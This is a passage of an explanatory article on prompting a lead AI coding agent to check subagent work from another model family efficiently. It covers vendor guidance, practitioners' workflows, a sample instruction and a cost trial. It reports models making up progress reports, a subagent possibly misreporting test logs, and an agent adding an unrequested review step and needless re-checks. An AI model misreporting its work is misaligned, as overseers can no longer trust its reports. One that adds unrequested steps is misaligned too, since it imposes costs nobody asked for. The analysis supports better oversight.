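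According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than users want, but it can also run broader tests than a small coding task requires. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model that, once the required checks pass, it should repeat or widen them only if something has changed, failed or remains in doubt. For the newer models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests asking for a final check that the work meets the whole request. It also suggests skipping new tests unless the user or the project requires them, or existing tests would miss a specific regression.

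Two of Anthropic's reports come close to a before-and-after measurement of checking. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes an instruction to add permanent tests only when they are requested or the project already keeps tests of that kind. With this instruction, unrequested additions and extra test code fell substantially, and task success did not measurably change. The instruction doesn't limit temporary checks, so the result doesn't show that the model checked less.

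Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding tests. Anthropic moved the material on verification and code review into skills, which are files that the model loads when it needs them. According to word counts of captured prompts in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, the Opus prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830 (a 69% cut) with Claude Code's memory feature on, and to 514 (81%) with it off. Because Anthropic removed so much at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the verification instructions.

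### Rules that practitioners use

Theo Browne, a developer who makes programming videos, used Claude Fable 5 as a lead agent that called GPT-5.5 through Codex. YouTube Summaries' *A proper Fable 5 workflow* (2026) describes the rules he presented in a July video. Browne rated each model on cost, intelligence (how hard a problem the model can handle unsupervised) and taste (such as code quality and interface design). GPT-5.5 scored high on intelligence and was almost free under his subscription, but he rated its taste as weak. Fable therefore sent it clearly specified, mechanical work and kept user-facing work for models with a taste score above 7.

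These ratings are Browne's opinions, but they give the lead more specific guidance than the name "GPT". A low score for taste is a reason to look closely at an interface that GPT-5.5 designed, but not to re-test a data migration.

Two of Browne's rules deal directly with checking. When Codex reviewed code, Claude had to verify Codex's claims against the code before presenting them, which limited the check to those claims. When Codex operated the computer for Claude, for example by clicking through an app, Browne suggested telling Codex to state clearly if it found nothing, so that Claude wouldn't run the job again.

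The second rule suggests that some re-checking is due more to unclear replies than to a poor assessment of the other model's work. An empty reply could mean that Codex looked and found no problem, or that it crashed before it looked. Running the job again is reasonable in that case, but Codex can remove the ambiguity by stating the outcome in one plain sentence. Browne also noticed that Claude tended to over-prompt Codex, as if it were another Claude, and he recommended simpler briefs.

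Browne used this set-up to clear about 16 stalled pull requests. A team of 48 agents first sorted them. Sixteen agents investigated and the rest apparently judged, and the judges were unanimous on 14 of the 16 pull requests. The lead then worked for five hours and merged 11 or 12 pull requests, each after automated reviewers had approved it. Browne tested the result himself and with other agents. The testing used more tokens than producing the work and found almost nothing to fix.

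Browne concluded that he still wasn't pushing the model hard enough. The review may also have been excessive, depending on how likely and how serious Browne had reason to think errors were. The clean result justifies a lower estimate of the error rate for the next batch, and probably fewer checks.

Willison told Claude to hand coding tasks to cheaper models. Claude saved a longer version of the rule for future sessions, which sent substantial coding to Sonnet and trivial edits to Haiku. It also added a step Willison hadn't asked for, in which the main model reviews each result before committing it. The saved rule doesn't limit that review. Willison found that his Fable allowance was lasting longer, but he didn't measure costs or errors, and all the models involved were Claude models.

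Old instructions can also cause re-checking. Provencher writes in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that earlier models needed encouragement to run tests, but Astra runs them anyway, so the same instructions can now lead to unnecessary testing. Provencher adds that a project's instructions may guide several different models, and instructions that help Sol may constrain Astra too much. In a mixed team, a shared instruction such as "always run the full test suite" could make the subagent run every test and the lead run them all again, which an observer might mistake for distrust.

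Of these practitioners, only Browne had one model family delegate to another. He doesn't report that Claude distrusted Codex before he added the ratings, or that he measured any change afterwards. The claim that prompting corrects a bias against another family's work therefore rests on anecdote. Telling a model not to be biased may not help either. It had no effect in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, though newer models may respond better.

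### An instruction before and after

The example below is invented. It continues the cache job, where Fable leads and Sol fixes bugs. This is the kind of instruction a frustrated user might write:

> Send routine bug fixes to Codex. Codex makes mistakes, so NEVER trust its work. ALWAYS verify everything, double-check all the tests and fix anything that looks wrong.

It doesn't specify how often Codex is wrong, which checks to make or when to stop, and it lets the lead rewrite working code. The capitals may also encourage needless checks. Anthropic warns that emphatic commands written for older models could make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse tools, and suggests ordinary wording instead.

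A better version might be:

> Send routine bug fixes to GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex. Describe the fault, and include any facts about our customers or data that the code doesn't show. Of Sol's last 200 fixes of this kind, 12 were wrong. Ask Sol for the patch, a test that reproduces the reported fault, and the test logs from before and after the fix. If Sol changes nothing, it should say so and list what it examined. Check the patch once when it arrives. Read the changed lines, make sure the new test reproduces the reported fault, and confirm from the logs that this test failed before the fix and that it and the full suite passed afterwards. If the patch passes, accept it. Check further only if the code has changed since, or if you can name an input that you expect to give a wrong result. If the patch affects logins, payments or who can see customer data, get one independent review before accepting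 it. If you find a problem, report the line, the input and the expected result to Sol, and don't edit the patch yourself. If Sol's second attempt also fails, stop and ask me.

Line 1 is meant to prevent errors, which usually takes less work than catching them. In the cache job, it should prompt Fable to mention that two companies can have users with the same number.

The second line replaces "makes mistakes" with a number the lead can use, which needs to come from a real record. With 12 failures in 200 fixes, a standard calculation gives a range of about 3.5% to 10% for Sol's true failure rate. With one failure in 20, the range would be about 1% to 24%, which is too wide to be much use. A user worried about bias could add the record of Claude subagents on the same kind of job, to give the lead a reason to treat the two alike if their records are alike.

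Line 3 requires evidence so that the lead doesn't have to either trust Sol's report or repeat its work. Anthropic found that a similar instruction, which told Fable 5 to back each claim about its own progress with a tool result from the session, nearly eliminated made-up progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The same requirement may work for a subagent, but it's safer to have the software save the test logs automatically, since Sol could misreport them.

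The fourth line lists the checks. Fable reads the changed lines instead of every file in the affected part of the program, and it reads the log of the full test suite instead of running the suite again. It also has to look at what the new test does, because a test could fail before the fix and pass after it but be unrelated to the customer's complaint.

Line 5, the stopping rule, is stricter than OpenAI's version, which allows more testing if a concern is unresolved. A model can nearly always come up with another concern, so the line requires a specific input. The exception covers errors serious enough to justify another check under the break-even rule, such as a mistake in the cache fix.

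Line 6 lets the lead report problems but not rewrite the patch, to avoid regressions like those in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. As a result, even a trivial fix takes an extra exchange. The line deliberately doesn't limit reports to serious problems. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 may take such a limit literally and report less, and suggests collecting all findings and filtering them in a separate pass.

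This instruction is more prescriptive than Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who help build Claude Code, would recommend. Willison passed on their tip that letting Fable judge when to write tests is better than giving it rules. A user who prefers that approach could replace lines 4 and 5 with a request to use its judgement. The other lines would still be useful, because Fable can't work out Sol's record or the user's customer data for itself.

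### A small trial

A team could compare the two instructions on its own code before adopting either:

1. Collect 80 old patches that are known to be correct. Leave 40 as they are and plant one realistic error in each of the others. Write hidden tests that show which patches work.
2. Give the lead each patch in a fresh session, once with the old instruction and once with the new one.
3. Run both versions again with the same patches attributed to a Claude subagent. Change only the worker's name, and state the same error rate for both workers.
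4. If the lead reports a problem, let the same live model respond once, whichever name is on the patch. Then run the hidden tests on the final code.
5. Record the repeat tests, the cost, the planted errors caught and the regressions.

This makes 320 sessions. Here, a repeat test means rerunning a test that has already passed when the code hasn't changed since. Regressions can happen even if the lead never edits anything, since the worker may break a correct patch in response to a mistaken report. Step 3 can't be blinded, because the team is measuring whether the name the lead sees matters.

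The trial can distinguish a prompt that corrects bias from one that just reduces checking:

bias removed = (Sol's repeats − Claude's repeats, old instruction) − (Sol's repeats − Claude's repeats, new instruction)

Suppose the lead averages 3 repeat tests on patches labelled Sol and 2 on patches labelled Claude, and the new instruction cuts these averages to 1.5 and 0.5. The instruction saves money because the lead repeats fewer tests, but the gap is still 1, so the lead is no less biased. If the averages had fallen to 0.6 and 0.5, the instruction would have removed most of the bias. The team could run a third version without line 2 to test whether stating the error rate makes a difference.

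The costs need adjusting, because half of the patches in the trial are wrong and only 6% are in normal use. As an invented example:

| Instruction | Cost per correct patch | Cost per wrong patch | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $1.80 | $2.00 | 90% |
| New | $0.40 | $0.90 | 80% |

At a 6% error rate, the old instruction costs 0.94 × $1.80 + 0.06 × $2.00 = $1.81 per patch, and the new one costs 0.94 × $0.40 + 0.06 × $0.90 = $0.43. Over 1,000 patches, the new instruction saves about $1,380 but lets through six more errors. If neither version causes regressions, the new one is better as long as a missed error costs less than about $230.

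A trial with 40 planted errors is enough to expose a bad instruction, but not to prove that an instruction is safe. Even if the lead caught all 40, it could still miss up to about 7% of similar errors. A team whose errors do serious damage would need a larger trial.

### When an instruction is too trusting

A user tired of paying for checks might write, "Sol is an expert programmer. Trust its results and don't waste time checking them." In the trial, this prompt would probably score very well on repeat tests and cost. But if 6% of Sol's patches fail, the lead would accept about 60 wrong ones per 1,000. Checking all 1,000 at 50 cents each would cost $500. If the checks fixed 80% of the wrong patches and broke nothing, they would prevent 48 errors, so skipping them loses money if an error costs more than about $10.

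More careful wording can also fail. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 tells the model not to write tests that merely mirror the implementation when a change is reversible and low-impact. That rule is sensible for a new button label, but a model could easily classify the cache fix as low-impact too, since it may change only one line. The existing tests passed despite the bug, so only a new test would catch a failed fix. OpenAI's wording for GPT-6.2 is safer here because it allows a new test when the existing ones would miss a specific regression.

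Browne's request for a clear "found nothing" has a similar weakness, because an agent that couldn't log in to the app could truthfully report that it had found no problems. Line 3 of the example therefore also requires Sol to list what it examined.

The error rate stated in an instruction can end up too low. The 6% applies to one version of Sol on routine bug fixes, and it may be far too low for a database migration. The rate can also appear to fall because the lead is checking less. If the lead's new checks catch only half of Sol's errors, a 6% failure rate will look like 3% in the team's log. Someone may then put 3% in the instruction, which gives the lead a reason to check even less. To avoid this, the team could pick one patch in 20 at random, check it thoroughly whatever the lead decided, and update the rate from those results alone.
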